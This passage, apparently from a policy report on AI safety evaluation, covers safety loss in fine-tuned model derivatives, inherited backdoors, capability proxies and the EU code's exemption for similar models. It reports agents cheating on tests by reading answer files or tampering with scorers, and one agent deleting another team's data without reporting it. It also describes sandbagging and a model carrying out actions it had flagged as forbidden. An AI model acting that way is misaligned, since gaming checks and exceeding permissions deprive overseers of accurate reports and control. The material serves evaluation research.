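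| Llama model | Purpose of the training | Change in safety score | Change in cyber-misuse score | Difference in one block of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-instruction model | None, since the chat model came from it | −17.5 | −34.5 | 18.3% |
| Aegis | Conversation, with a safety dataset | −14.2 | −29.9 | 18.3% |
| Instruct-v2-FC | Using software functions | −5.7 | +4.3 | 1.3% |
| code-instruct | Writing code | −3.1 | −2.1 | 18.3% |
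| CyberXP | Assessing cyber threats | −2.0 | +16.2 | 3.8% |
| Abliterated | Removing refusals | −1.9 | +0.7 | 3.4% |
| APIGen | Using software functions | −1.1 | −4.9 | 0.9% |
| Vikhr | Step-by-step reasoning | +6.2 | +11.6 | 2.4% |

The reported average safety loss for the Llama group is 4.9 points, with individual results ranging from a 6.2-point gain to a 17.5-point loss. But the largest loss is for the pre-instruction model, which is the chat model's ancestor, not its derivative. Without that model, the average loss falls to about 3.1 points.

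Two other models may not belong in the comparison either. In the block the researchers measured, the weights of Aegis and code-instruct are as far from the chat model's as the pre-instruction model's are, while those of the other five derivatives are much closer. This suggests that Aegis and code-instruct were built from the pre-instruction model, although the paper doesn't confirm it. Without those two, the average loss falls to 0.9 points. Compared with the pre-instruction model, Aegis would have gained 3.3 points instead of losing 14.2. Evaluators therefore need to know which model a derivative came from before they can judge whether it inherited its parent's safety.

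The average change in safety across a group of derivatives is the wrong measure of whether they kept their parent's safeguards, because gains and losses cancel out. The four Qwen derivatives gained 0.7 points of safety on average, but one lost 13.5 points and another gained 18.5. Ignoring direction, the average change was 8.8 points, compared with 4.9 for the seven Llama derivatives. A company chooses a single derivative, and its safety may have changed far more than the group average.

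Averaging across different kinds of behaviour can also hide large changes. The Qwen model that gained 18.5 points on safety also lost 29.7 points on harmless requests, but its overall score fell by only 0.9 points because the large changes nearly cancelled out. Much of its apparent safety improvement may have come from refusing more requests of every kind. All four Qwen derivatives became worse at answering harmless requests, by 20.1 points on average.

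A model's name and purpose predicted its results poorly. Aegis had a safety dataset but a low safety score, while the model whose maker had removed its refusals lost only 1.9 points. This may be partly because the researchers used a system prompt to instruct every model to refuse unsafe requests. Without that prompt, the models could give more harmful answers.

The scores also come from a majority vote of three language models, which agreed unanimously on only 22.4% of the answers they judged after the researchers applied their patch. Small changes in the table may therefore be noise. The sample can't be used to estimate a rate for the whole hub, because the researchers deliberately chose well-documented and varied models. It can still show that some public derivatives differ greatly from the official model that a user would probably take to be the parent.

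### A shared patch for a whole family

Han and Takahashi also tried to restore safety without testing or retraining each derivative first. They ran the official chat model on harmful and harmless prompts and recorded its internal activity just before it answered. In each layer, they subtracted the average for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. The difference, scaled to a standard length, gives a direction v that helps to distinguish the two kinds of request. They then changed certain weights W throughout the network:

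new W = W + λ × v(vᵀW)

The last term is the part of the block's output that lies along v. With λ set to 0.2, the patch makes that part 20% stronger and leaves the rest unchanged. Computing the directions for a small family takes a minute or two on one older graphics card. Users can load the resulting file with any derivative whose architecture matches, and remove it later. For the two larger families, the researchers set λ to 0.4.

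| Average change in score after the patch | Refusing harmful requests | Refusing cyber misuse | Answering harmless requests | General ability | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion weights | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 | +2.3 |
| Qwen, 1.7 billion | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 | +2.8 |
| Llama, 8 billion | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 | +0.6 |
| Qwen, 27 billion | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 | −0.4 |

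The small Llama group's average safety score rose above that of the official chat model. Its overall score recovered about 55% of what it had lost, and the small Qwen group's recovered about 36%. However, the models refused more harmless requests. This increase was greatest among the largest models, whose overall score fell slightly. Three of the small Llama models also became worse overall, by 1.1 to 2.0 points.

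The safety gain is less certain than the table suggests. Using only the Llama judge's verdicts, or only the Gemma judge's, turns the 8.5-point gain into a loss of 0.1 points. Using only the Qwen judge's verdicts raises the gain to 12.1. These comparisons leave out two of the derivatives, but that is unlikely to explain such a large disagreement. The test prompts also came from the same benchmarks as the prompts used to build the patch, so the patch may work less well on unfamiliar requests.

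Retraining a single model can make it safer with less loss of usefulness. Latif and colleagues used 30 training prompts to reduce the share of unsafe answers from VibeThinker, a small reasoning model, from 15.4% to 9.9%, while its score on a maths test barely changed. They tried this on one model in one training run, and the same AI judge scored answers in both training and evaluation.

A patch might make an untested derivative safer, but it doesn't replace testing. Han and Takahashi recommend measuring a model with and without the patch before any high-stakes release. They also plan to restrict access to the patch files, because someone could apply the change in reverse to weaken refusals.

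### Faults that pass from parent to derivative

A derivative can also inherit a fault that nobody found in its parent. Suppose 1,000 unrelated models each have a 1% chance of a serious hidden fault, so about ten of them will probably have one. If the models are instead derivatives of a single parent with the same 1% chance, and they always inherit its faults, the expected number is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that none is faulty and a 1% chance that all of them are. In a family as large as Qwen's, one missed fault could spread to a great many models.

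Further training doesn't necessarily remove a hidden fault from a parent model. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to misbehave only when a particular trigger appeared, and the behaviour survived standard safety training. They planted the fault deliberately, so the experiment shows that a hidden fault can persist, but not how often real parent models have one.

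Faults can also pass to models trained on a parent's output. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a trait, such as a preference for owls or a tendency to give harmful advice, and had it generate data with no apparent connection to the trait, such as lists of numbers. A second model trained on that data often picked up the trait. The effect generally disappeared when the two models came from different base models, so it is a particular concern among models in the same family. Filtering the data for harmful content would not reliably prevent it.

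More tests of derivatives help only if they can detect the inherited fault. If the tests don't include the input that triggers it, every derivative will pass, and the results will look like independent evidence even though every test missed the same fault. A thorough assessment of a popular parent is therefore worth more than the parent's own share of use suggests.

When evaluators find a fault in a parent model, they have good reason to suspect its derivatives, but they can't assume that every one has it. The smaller Qwen model that Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested gave harmful answers 27.0% of the time before it was trained on maths and only 8.5% afterwards. The sensible response is to warn people who use the derivatives and retest the most widely used ones for that fault.

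### When inheritance is reasonable

How far a parent's results can stand in for a test depends on what changed and on which property is at stake.

| Derivative | Parent's capability results | Parent's refusal results |
|---|---|---|
| Quantized copy at 4 bits or more | Reasonable | Reasonable where the stakes are low |
| Short fine-tune on an unrelated subject | Reasonable as an upper limit, after strong elicitation | A starting guess that needs a light test |
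| Fine-tune on a hazardous subject | Not reasonable | Not reasonable |
| Fine-tune that removes refusals | Reasonable if evaluators also tested the parent without refusals | Not reasonable |
| Merge, or long specialist training | Not reasonable | Not reasonable |
| Same weights with new settings | Reasonable unless the settings add tools or more reasoning | A starting guess that needs a light test |

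Fraser and colleagues cite experiments in which copies quantized to 2 bits were more vulnerable than copies quantized to 4 or 8 bits. Heavily compressed models therefore need their own tests.

How far the parent scores above the required safety threshold also matters. In three of the four groups in the NICT audit, at least one derivative lost 13 or 14 points of safety compared with the official model. If a company needs a score of at least 80, a parent with 82 offers little assurance about an untested derivative, while a parent with 98 could lose 14 points and still pass. These losses come from a small and deliberately varied sample, so a 14-point loss is a possible outcome but not an upper limit.

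Applying a parent model's safety results to a derivative requires a reliable record of the derivative's parent, training data and settings, which many uploaders don't provide. A small refusal test avoids much of this problem because it measures the derivative directly. The test should include harmless requests as well as harmful ones, since a model that refuses everything would otherwise look safe. Someone should also read a sample of the answers in case the automated judge has misclassified nonsense as harmful.

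## Capability proxies for choosing what to test

A capability proxy is an easily obtained measure, such as the amount of computation used in training or a score on a quick benchmark, that evaluators use in place of tests for dangerous capabilities. They can use it to sort a long list of untested versions and start with the most capable. Unlike inheritance, a proxy works even if evaluators don't know a version's parent or haven't tested that parent.

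### The argument for proxies

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- Severe harm requires a highly capable model.
- Evaluators can estimate capability cheaply.
- Models with low estimates can therefore wait.

Many developers' safety rules rely on the first premise. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, these rules name in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risk without enough safeguards. One example is helping people with basic technical training make and use a biological weapon. A model that can't describe a simple laboratory procedure correctly is unlikely to provide that help.

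The premise is weaker for harms that depend on volume. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that a model working below human level could still enable unprecedented attacks by automating them. For example, a small model can write a million passable scam emails. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, manipulation is one of four risks that developers must always assess under the EU code. This risk may also depend as much on how many people a model interacts with as on how capable it is.

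"Highly capable" also has to mean a fixed level of ability. The best models improve every year, so a mid-ranked model today may match the best model of a year or two ago. If that earlier model could help with a weapon, the mid-ranked one probably can too, and its safeguards may be worse. A cut-off that always excluded the bottom 90% of models from testing would therefore leave a larger number of dangerous models untested each year.

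The second premise requires the proxy to track the dangerous capability. An earlier paper, *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), gives the condition that success on the proxy task must be necessary for success on the dangerous one. Writing simple programs is plausibly necessary for writing new malware, so a model that can't program probably can't write malware. Success on the proxy task doesn't have to guarantee success on the dangerous one. In Hong and colleagues' trial, models that did very well on written biology tests gave beginners no clear advantage in the laboratory, which shows only that a high score can be a false alarm.

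Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators could justify using such proxies to assess misuse by people, provided they understand the routes to harm as well as an attacker would. They see no way to justify using them for an AI system acting on its own, because the system might succeed by a method no human would use and never need the skill that the proxy task tests.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion depends on the assumption that delaying a test does little harm. That is reasonable if evaluators will test the model within a month, but on a fast-growing public hub, they may never test it.

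### Training compute

Training compute is the simplest proxy because measuring it doesn't require running the model. Legislators like it because a developer can calculate it from the planned number of weights and training tokens before training begins.

| Threshold, in operations | Law | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | EU AI Act | Transparency and copyright duties |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | Safety evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports and security |
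| 10^26 | California's SB 53 | Safety and transparency duties for frontier developers |

Training compute can help evaluators decide which parent models to test first, but it is almost useless for choosing among their derivatives. An ordinary fine-tune adds so little to its parent's total that all the short fine-tunes of one parent, including any that specialise in hacking, have practically the same compute.

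Outsiders also have trouble finding the figures because leading developers usually keep them secret for competitive reasons. Anthropic says that public estimates of its figures have been too high.

### Benchmark scores and a combined index

A benchmark tests the finished model, so it can distinguish a derivative from its parent. Light benchmarks take little compute to run, and the score is usually the percentage of correct answers. But each covers a narrow subject and a limited range of difficulty. Models tested on different benchmarks also can't be compared directly, and this is the usual case on public hubs.

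Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, deal with this by placing models and benchmarks on the same scale. Their model of a score is

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. When they are equal, the formula predicts a score of 50%. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the score between 0% and 100%. The slope α determines how quickly scores rise with capability. It is high if the questions are similarly hard and low if they range from easy to very hard.

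The researchers collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs, and left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. They then fitted C, D and α to make the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. Many sets of values fit equally well, since adding 1 to every C and every D doesn't change the predictions. The researchers therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense test, to 0 and its slope to 1. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 from March 2023 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4o has 1.77 and GPT-5 at its high setting has 2.65.

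Once the benchmarks have known difficulties, a new model needs only a few scores. As a reference page titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes, any subset of the benchmarks will do. Rearranging the formula gives the capability that a score s implies:

C = D + ln(s ÷ (1 − s)) ÷ α

Suppose that a new fine-tune takes three tests, with invented difficulties and slopes.

| Test | Difficulty (D) | Slope (α) | Score | Capability implied |
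|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.0 | 2 | 80% | 1.69 |
| Medium | 2.0 | 3 | 35% | 1.79 |
| Hard | 2.6 | 4 | 5% | 1.86 |

For the easy test, ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2) is about 1.39, and adding half of that to 1.0 gives 1.69. The value that best fits all three scores is about 1.78. The medium test influences this estimate most because its score is the most sensitive to small changes in capability. At 1.78, the fine-tune is about as capable as GPT-4o and far below GPT-5. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year in the researchers' data, so the fine-tune is around 19 months of progress behind GPT-5.

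Ho and colleagues tested whether the index predicts anything beyond its own benchmarks by comparing it with METR's time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. The index accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, accounted for 75%, and the median among the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. Their conversion formula gives the imaginary fine-tune a time horizon of about seven minutes, compared with about three hours for GPT-5. The comparison is decent evidence that a combined index is a better proxy than most single benchmarks, although a time horizon doesn't measure danger.

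Small differences on the index mean little. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses a rescaled version, gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an uncertainty range of 151.5 to 158.4. Anthropic has built its own version to judge whether a new model is unusual for its date. According to a passage quoted in *Over eight months of progress in two*, Anthropic fitted a line through the scores of eight earlier models, with a slope of 13.6 points a year. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 1.0 point above the line, which is about a month of progress at that rate and within the margin of error.

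### What compute misses

In December 2026 Anthropic gave the best evidence so far against relying on compute alone. Most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that set performance records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the total includes the later stages of training as well as the first, so it isn't low merely because Anthropic left those stages out.

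A rule that applied only above 10^26 operations would miss those models, as Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish himself concluded, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news article. McCandlish also said that relying on this threshold had left the Hugging Face break-in outside the scope of regulation. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June it has recommended 10^25. It expects the lower threshold to cover more of its own models, and perhaps to affect it more than most competitors, because it believes it trains more efficiently than they do. The same evidence counts against raising the EU's threshold to 10^26.

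The disclosure covers only one company, and "most" allows for exceptions. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov notes that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26. If so, compute would still rank Anthropic's models roughly in order of capability. The disclosure is a stronger objection to using a fixed compute cut-off than to using compute as one piece of evidence among several.

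Ho and colleagues' estimates help to explain why a cut-off becomes outdated. They model capability as

C = k × ln(F) + b

F is training compute, k is the capability gained per unit increase in ln(F), and b is the quality of the training methods. Within three families of Llama models, each trained with a single recipe, k averaged 0.168, so ten times the compute adds 0.168 × ln(10), or about 0.39 units of capability. Better methods added about 0.297 units a year with no extra compute. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year.

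At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations today will need only 10^25 in about 15 months. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from no fall at all to a 50-fold fall each year. At the upper end, the same tenfold fall would take seven months. A legislator who sets a fixed compute threshold has to expect to revise it, without knowing how soon.

A small distilled model can also be much more capable than its training compute suggests, because that figure omits the compute used to train its teacher model. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from this analysis for this reason.

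Pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, avoids some of these problems because better methods also lower it. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies use it with other measurements to set common limits on development. However, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, explains that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to solve science problems and write code. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. The test configurations varied, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but choosing models to test by loss alone would have put GPT-4.5 ahead of the more capable o3.

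### Capability does not settle propensity

Even a perfect measure of what a model can do would not show what it tends to do. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating here means taking a shortcut to a good score instead of doing the work, such as tampering with the scorer or crossing a boundary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

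The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. It had results for 20 models at launch, including these:

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Testing models in order of capability would put Astra and Fable near the front of the queue. Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's line of faster and cheaper models, would probably come much later, although it cheated nearly 80 times as often as Astra. Ranking the models by how often they cheated would almost reverse the order.

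The seven lowest cheating rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models, so the results can't show whether greater capability or the developer's training methods led to better behaviour. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, less than a third of the rate for Opus 5, but its uncertainty range runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Models also rank differently depending on the behaviour tested. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private ones to developers.

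A model's capability still affects how much damage its misbehaviour does. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, used a language model to review agents' reasoning and actions for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, and it treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the reviewer may miss some cases. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then carried them out. AISI warns that the consequences could grow as models improve, even if the rate of cheating stays constant, because more capable models may find more harmful methods that are harder to detect. An agent that cheats in 1% of runs could be more dangerous than one that cheats in 50% if each instance can do a hundred times as much damage.

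*Safetywashing* (2024) compared safety benchmarks with measures of general ability across dozens of models and found that many of the benchmarks were highly correlated with both ability and training compute. A developer could therefore present an ordinary gain in ability as a gain in safety. On these benchmarks, the less capable models, which a capability proxy puts last in line for testing, would also tend to have the worst safety scores. If a benchmark doesn't track ability, evaluators can't rely on the proxy and have to run the test.

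Later studies have measured misbehaviour in agents more directly, and the comparison of nine product families showed that it doesn't reliably fall as models improve. Small changes in training can also affect behaviour. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) found that contaminating 1% to 5% of the training data was enough to make a model dishonest on unrelated subjects. A change that small would hardly affect a capability index and wouldn't show up in a compute total.

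### How proxies fail

Underestimating a model's capability is worse than overestimating it, because evaluators may then leave a dangerous model untested.

Specialised fine-tunes are the most obvious models for a single capability index to miss, because the index assumes that a model which is better at one thing is better at everything. Ho and colleagues found that this assumption works fairly well on average, but Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one about identifying places from images, while Gemini models showed roughly the reverse pattern. Claude and Gemini are general-purpose models, whereas a derivative trained only to find software flaws could have an unremarkable index and still be excellent at hacking, especially if the screen contains no hacking test.

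The index can help detect some of these cases. The imaginary fine-tune with a capability of 1.78 should score about 34% on the medium test. If that test measured hacking and the fine-tune scored 80%, the gap would be a good reason to assess its ability to carry out cyberattacks, whatever its general rank. A screen for dangerous specialists should therefore include at least one light test for each hazard and flag scores far above the prediction.

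Added tools can raise a model's ability after the screen, without any change to its weights. On one set of tasks in the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a common type of software flaw. Barnett and Thiergart describe how a project called Naptime gave the same model better supporting software, which raised its success rate to 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. A low score with few tools is reassuring only about people who use the model with few tools, so evaluators who had put GPT-4 Turbo at the back of the queue because of its 5% score would have badly underestimated its ability.

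Benchmarks also stop being informative when models score too high on them. With a slope of 3, a rise from 50% to 51% corresponds to about nine days of progress among the best models, while a rise from 98% to 99% corresponds to about five months. A few faulty questions or lucky guesses could hide the difference between 98% and 99%. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Saturation is less of a problem for a screen meant to set aside weak models. If a model reaches the top of an easy test, evaluators can give it a harder one.

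Training a model on a benchmark inflates the model's score, whether the developer includes the actual questions or many similar ones. Gray Swan keeps its test items private for this reason. An agent can also find the answers during the test, which NIST, the American standards agency, calls solution contamination.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) shows how much cheating can distort a ranking. The study gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under each of three prompts and checked all 1,518 records individually. With the ordinary prompt, the models passed an average of 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. For example, they searched the internet for published solutions or read the answer from files belonging to the test system. One model didn't cheat at all, while cheating inflated some others' scores as much as fivefold. Such uneven inflation can change the models' order,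 whereas inflating every score by the same proportion would not.

The strictest prompt telling the models not to cheat reduced the share of attempts with cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the instructions made four models cheat more. Somebody therefore has to read the records, at least for models near the cut-off, so using an agent benchmark as a proxy takes more work than it first appears.

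A model that recognises a test can deliberately score badly. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a model that notices a hacking test and hides its skill. Further training can sometimes bring the skill out, but only where people can supply examples of success. Training compute is a better proxy than test scores in this respect, because a model can't change it by underperforming. A version that scores far below others with similar compute and methods deserves a closer look. The cause will usually be poor training or a clumsy prompt, both of which are worth knowing about.

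### Ranking models for attention

The best argument for proxies is that they only need to rank models for testing. A proxy is useful for this if it puts dangerous models near the top more often than random selection or a ranking by downloads would. It would have to be right about nearly every low-scoring model to certify untested models as safe. A proxy that put most of the dangerous versions in the top tenth would save evaluators a great deal of work, but it couldn't be used to certify the other nine tenths as safe.

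This defence also answers an objection to capability indices from Lewis (2026), who argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal units like degrees Celsius. A one-point gain may therefore mean much more at one end of the scale than at the other, but a testing queue needs only the order of the models. The objection has more force against developers' rules that require a new report when a model is "significantly" more capable, because those rules depend on how much more capable the model is.

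This defence is sound only if evaluators eventually test some of the lowest-ranked models. Otherwise, a low rank exempts a model from testing without anyone having decided that it should. OpenAI's release of GPT-4.1 without a system card came close to this. Evaluators could assess a small random sample of low-ranked versions to find out whether the proxy was missing dangerous ones. They could also add a short test of refusals and cheating to every capability screen.

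Evaluators can also combine proxies and act on the most worrying one. A parent model with very high compute would get a full assessment even if its scores were mediocre, as would a small fine-tune with a surprising score on a hacking test. According to Radar Digital, Anthropic's proposal for pacing AI development would similarly combine tests of the finished model's abilities with measures of how well it can escape monitoring and how much AI contributes to building its successors, and would give independent evaluators access to AI companies' internal work.

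## Exempting a model because it resembles a tested one

Besides lowering a model's priority for testing, a low capability score can help exempt it from some safety duties under Appendix 2 of the EU code's safety chapter, provided the model closely resembles one that has already passed a full assessment. This is the most detailed rule of its kind. Samwald and colleagues call the assessed model a "safe reference model" and the new one a "similarly safe or safer model".

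The code's drafters had reason to expect many similar models. In a statement reproduced in *Safety & Security Chapter*, Future of Life Institute's web edition of the text, they say they wrote for about 5 to 15 companies and cite estimates that hundreds of models would pass the AI Act's compute threshold within a few years. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk by Campos (2025), the founder of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, gives the typical case. A company trains several models together, such as Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, listed from largest to smallest. If it can show that Opus is safe and gives the other two similar safeguards, most of the work goes into Opus.

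An earlier draft of the code had a narrower rule for "safely derived models". METR's example framework, based on that draft, let a developer skip some or all of the assessment for a minor modification of a model the developer had already assessed. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, a comment on the draft, welcomed the reduction in duplicated effort. The final rule doesn't require the two models to be related, so a model trained from scratch can qualify, and being a close derivative of a tested model doesn't guarantee an exemption.

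### What counts as a reference model

The developer makes the comparison separately for each large-scale risk. A model could therefore be a safe reference for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks. It has to meet three requirements:

- Its developer has completed a full assessment, found the risk acceptable and sent the EU's AI Office a Model Report, which is the safety report the code requires before release. Models released before the code appeared on 10 July 2025 can qualify without this.
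- The company making the comparison knows enough about the model's design, capabilities, propensities, tools and safeguards.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is unacceptable.

The code assumes that a company knows enough about its own models. It assumes the same about another company's model only if the first company has everything it would need to fully assess that model, including the weights. Downloading a rival's open-weight model would rarely be enough, because the weights come without most of the information about how the rival trained and tested it.

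### The three conditions

The new model then has to meet three conditions of its own, again for each risk.

**Scenarios.** After working through how the model could cause harm, the developer foresees no risk scenario materially different from those for the reference model.

**Scores.** The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant, up-to-date light benchmarks, "within a negligible margin of error". The developer may disregard a minor capability increase that doesn't materially raise the risk.

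The developer knows of no difference between the models that it could reasonably foresee raising the risk materially, and it has no other reasonable grounds to believe the risk is materially higher.

The benchmarks for this comparison have to meet the code's quality requirements, unlike the light tests that developers run at trigger points, because Measure 3.2, the code's general rule on evaluations, applies to them. The requirements include strong elicitation, so a developer can't legitimately qualify a model by prompting it badly and recording a low score.

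The web edition words two of the conditions differently from the PDF. It requires benchmarks that measure both general ability and abilities specific to the risk, while the PDF requires only "relevant" ones. The more specific wording would help to catch a model that is unusually good at hacking despite ordinary general scores. But the web edition's list of differences, unlike the PDF's, leaves out the model's architecture and its "affordances", which include the tools it can use.

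### Which duties fall away

| Duty | When the exemption removes it |
|---|---|
| Evaluation by independent outsiders before release | For each risk on which the model qualifies |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | For each risk on which the model qualifies |
| Updating the Model Report every six months, for a developer's most capable models | Only if the model qualifies on every risk identified |
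| Publishing a summary of the Model Report | If the model is similarly safe or safer |
| Publishing a summary of the developer's safety framework | Only if all the developer's models are similarly safe or safer |

The developer of an exempted model still has to identify risks, run light tests throughout the model's life, monitor the model after release and report serious incidents. It must also send the AI Office a Model Report explaining how the exempted model and the tested one meet their criteria, and why no outside evaluator took part.

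A serious incident involving a similar model may be grounds for revising that report. The term "similar model" covers both reference models and the models exempted by comparison with them, so such an incident with a reference model is a reason to re-examine every model that relies on it.

Read literally, the exemption mostly removes outsiders from the process. No clause releases the developer from running its own evaluations under Measure 3.2. Others read the exemption more broadly. Campos expects companies to have "very few specific things to do" for the smaller models. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies that want to follow the code, commits them to full assessments only for risks on which a model doesn't qualify for the exemption. This reading has some support in the code, which refers elsewhere to "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the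 full assessment.

Evaluation coverage depends on how developers interpret the exemption. If they read it literally, an exempted model has fresh internal results of its own and adds nothing to the coverage debt. If they read it loosely, the model may have only a few benchmark scores, which measure capability and leave its propensities untested.

METR's template has become stricter. In August 2025 it listed lighter evaluations as something a company "may" do for an exempted model, but in the November version METR changed this to something the company "will still" do. The template is an example and doesn't necessarily reflect METR's view of a good framework.

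### Three invented models

Suppose a fully assessed reference model scores 80% on a test of general ability and 60% on a hacking test, and refuses 97% of harmful requests. Its developer wants to exempt three other models.

| Model | General ability | Hacking | Refusals | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller sibling | 72% | 48% | 97% | Qualifies |
| Fine-tune | 80% | 60% | 82% | Fails |
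| Same weights, new tools | 80% without the tools | 60% without the tools | 97% | Fails for cyberattacks |

The rule was made for models like the smaller sibling, which the developer trained on the same data and gave the same safeguards, and which is less capable on both tests. Timing could be an obstacle. The exemption requires that the AI Office has received the reference model's report, but the code lets a developer acting in good faith send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. It doesn't specify whether the interim report is enough. A developer launching both models on the same day would be wise to submit the full report before launch.

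A smaller model can also behave worse than a larger one, as Gemini 3.8 Flash did in Gray Swan's cheating tests. If the developer found a large gap of this kind between its two models, the smaller one might still qualify for an exemption from biological weapons testing, but exempting it from loss-of-control testing would be hard to justify.

The fine-tune meets the condition on scores, since its capabilities haven't changed. It fails the condition on known differences because it answers 18% of harmful requests, compared with 3% for the reference model. The developer could add a filter, test the fine-tune with it, and try again. A refusal test wouldn't work as a comparison benchmark because the condition on scores treats a lower result as safer, and a lower refusal rate is more dangerous.

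The third model has the same weights as the reference model but can now run programs and operate a computer, so the developer has to compare the version with tools against the version without them. Under the PDF's wording, the model doesn't qualify for the exemption because the tools are a known difference that foreseeably makes cyberattacks easier. It doesn't qualify under the web edition's shorter list either, because a model that can run its own attack code creates new risk scenarios.

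The equal scores probably wouldn't last either. The code's elicitation rules require developers to test a model with the tools its users are expected to have, and better supporting software can greatly raise a model's hacking scores. If the reference model is already on the market and the tools materially change what it can do, the developer must also finish a new full assessment before offering those tools.

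### Differences that nobody has looked for

This exemption depends on known differences, so a developer can qualify because it hasn't tested for any. If two developers make the same fine-tune, with the same drop in refusals, the one that tests refusals discovers the drop and has to bring in outside evaluators. The other doesn't test them, knows of no difference and claims the exemption. The exemption therefore favors the less careful developer and excludes the outside evaluators most likely to discover the drop.

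The code addresses this in several ways, including its clause on "other reasonable grounds". Researchers have repeatedly found that fine-tuning can weaken refusals, so the careless developer arguably had grounds to suspect a problem without running a test. But the developer could reply that the evidence is mixed, because fine-tuning sometimes lowers the rate of harmful answers. A general tendency is a good reason to test a model, but a weaker reason to believe that this particular model is materially more dangerous.

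Measure 3.2 addresses this better, at least if the exemption is read literally. It requires open-ended testing intended to find unexpected behaviour, and the developer can't skip that testing just because the model resembles a tested one. But the measure calls for tests of "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", and the "and/or" leaves developers some room to neglect propensities.

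The code also tells developers to allow for uncertainty with "a sufficiently wide safety margin". For benchmark scores, it is possible to work out what that might mean. Suppose that each model answers a separate set of n hacking questions and that both have a true success rate p. The standard error of the difference between their scores is

√(2 × p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

If the reference model scores 60% on a 400-question test, the standard error of the difference between its score and a similar model's is about 3.5 percentage points. To be 95% confident that the new model is no more capable than the reference model, the developer would want it to score about 5.7 points lower, or roughly 54%. With 10,000 questions, a gap of 1.1 points would be enough. Giving both models the same questions would usually reduce the required gap further.

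A developer that applied the safety margin would therefore reject a new model that scored 60%, the same as the reference model. But the condition on scores allows equal or even slightly higher results, and the code has no guidance on how to reconcile the two clauses. Since the margin is meant to protect against error, it makes sense to apply it first and allow minor increases only where the tests are precise enough to show that they are minor.

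Setting a margin for a difference is much harder when nobody has looked for that difference. The code's open-ended list of uncertainties gives two examples, measurement error and a lack of information about the reference model, but doesn't mention a lack of information about the new model.

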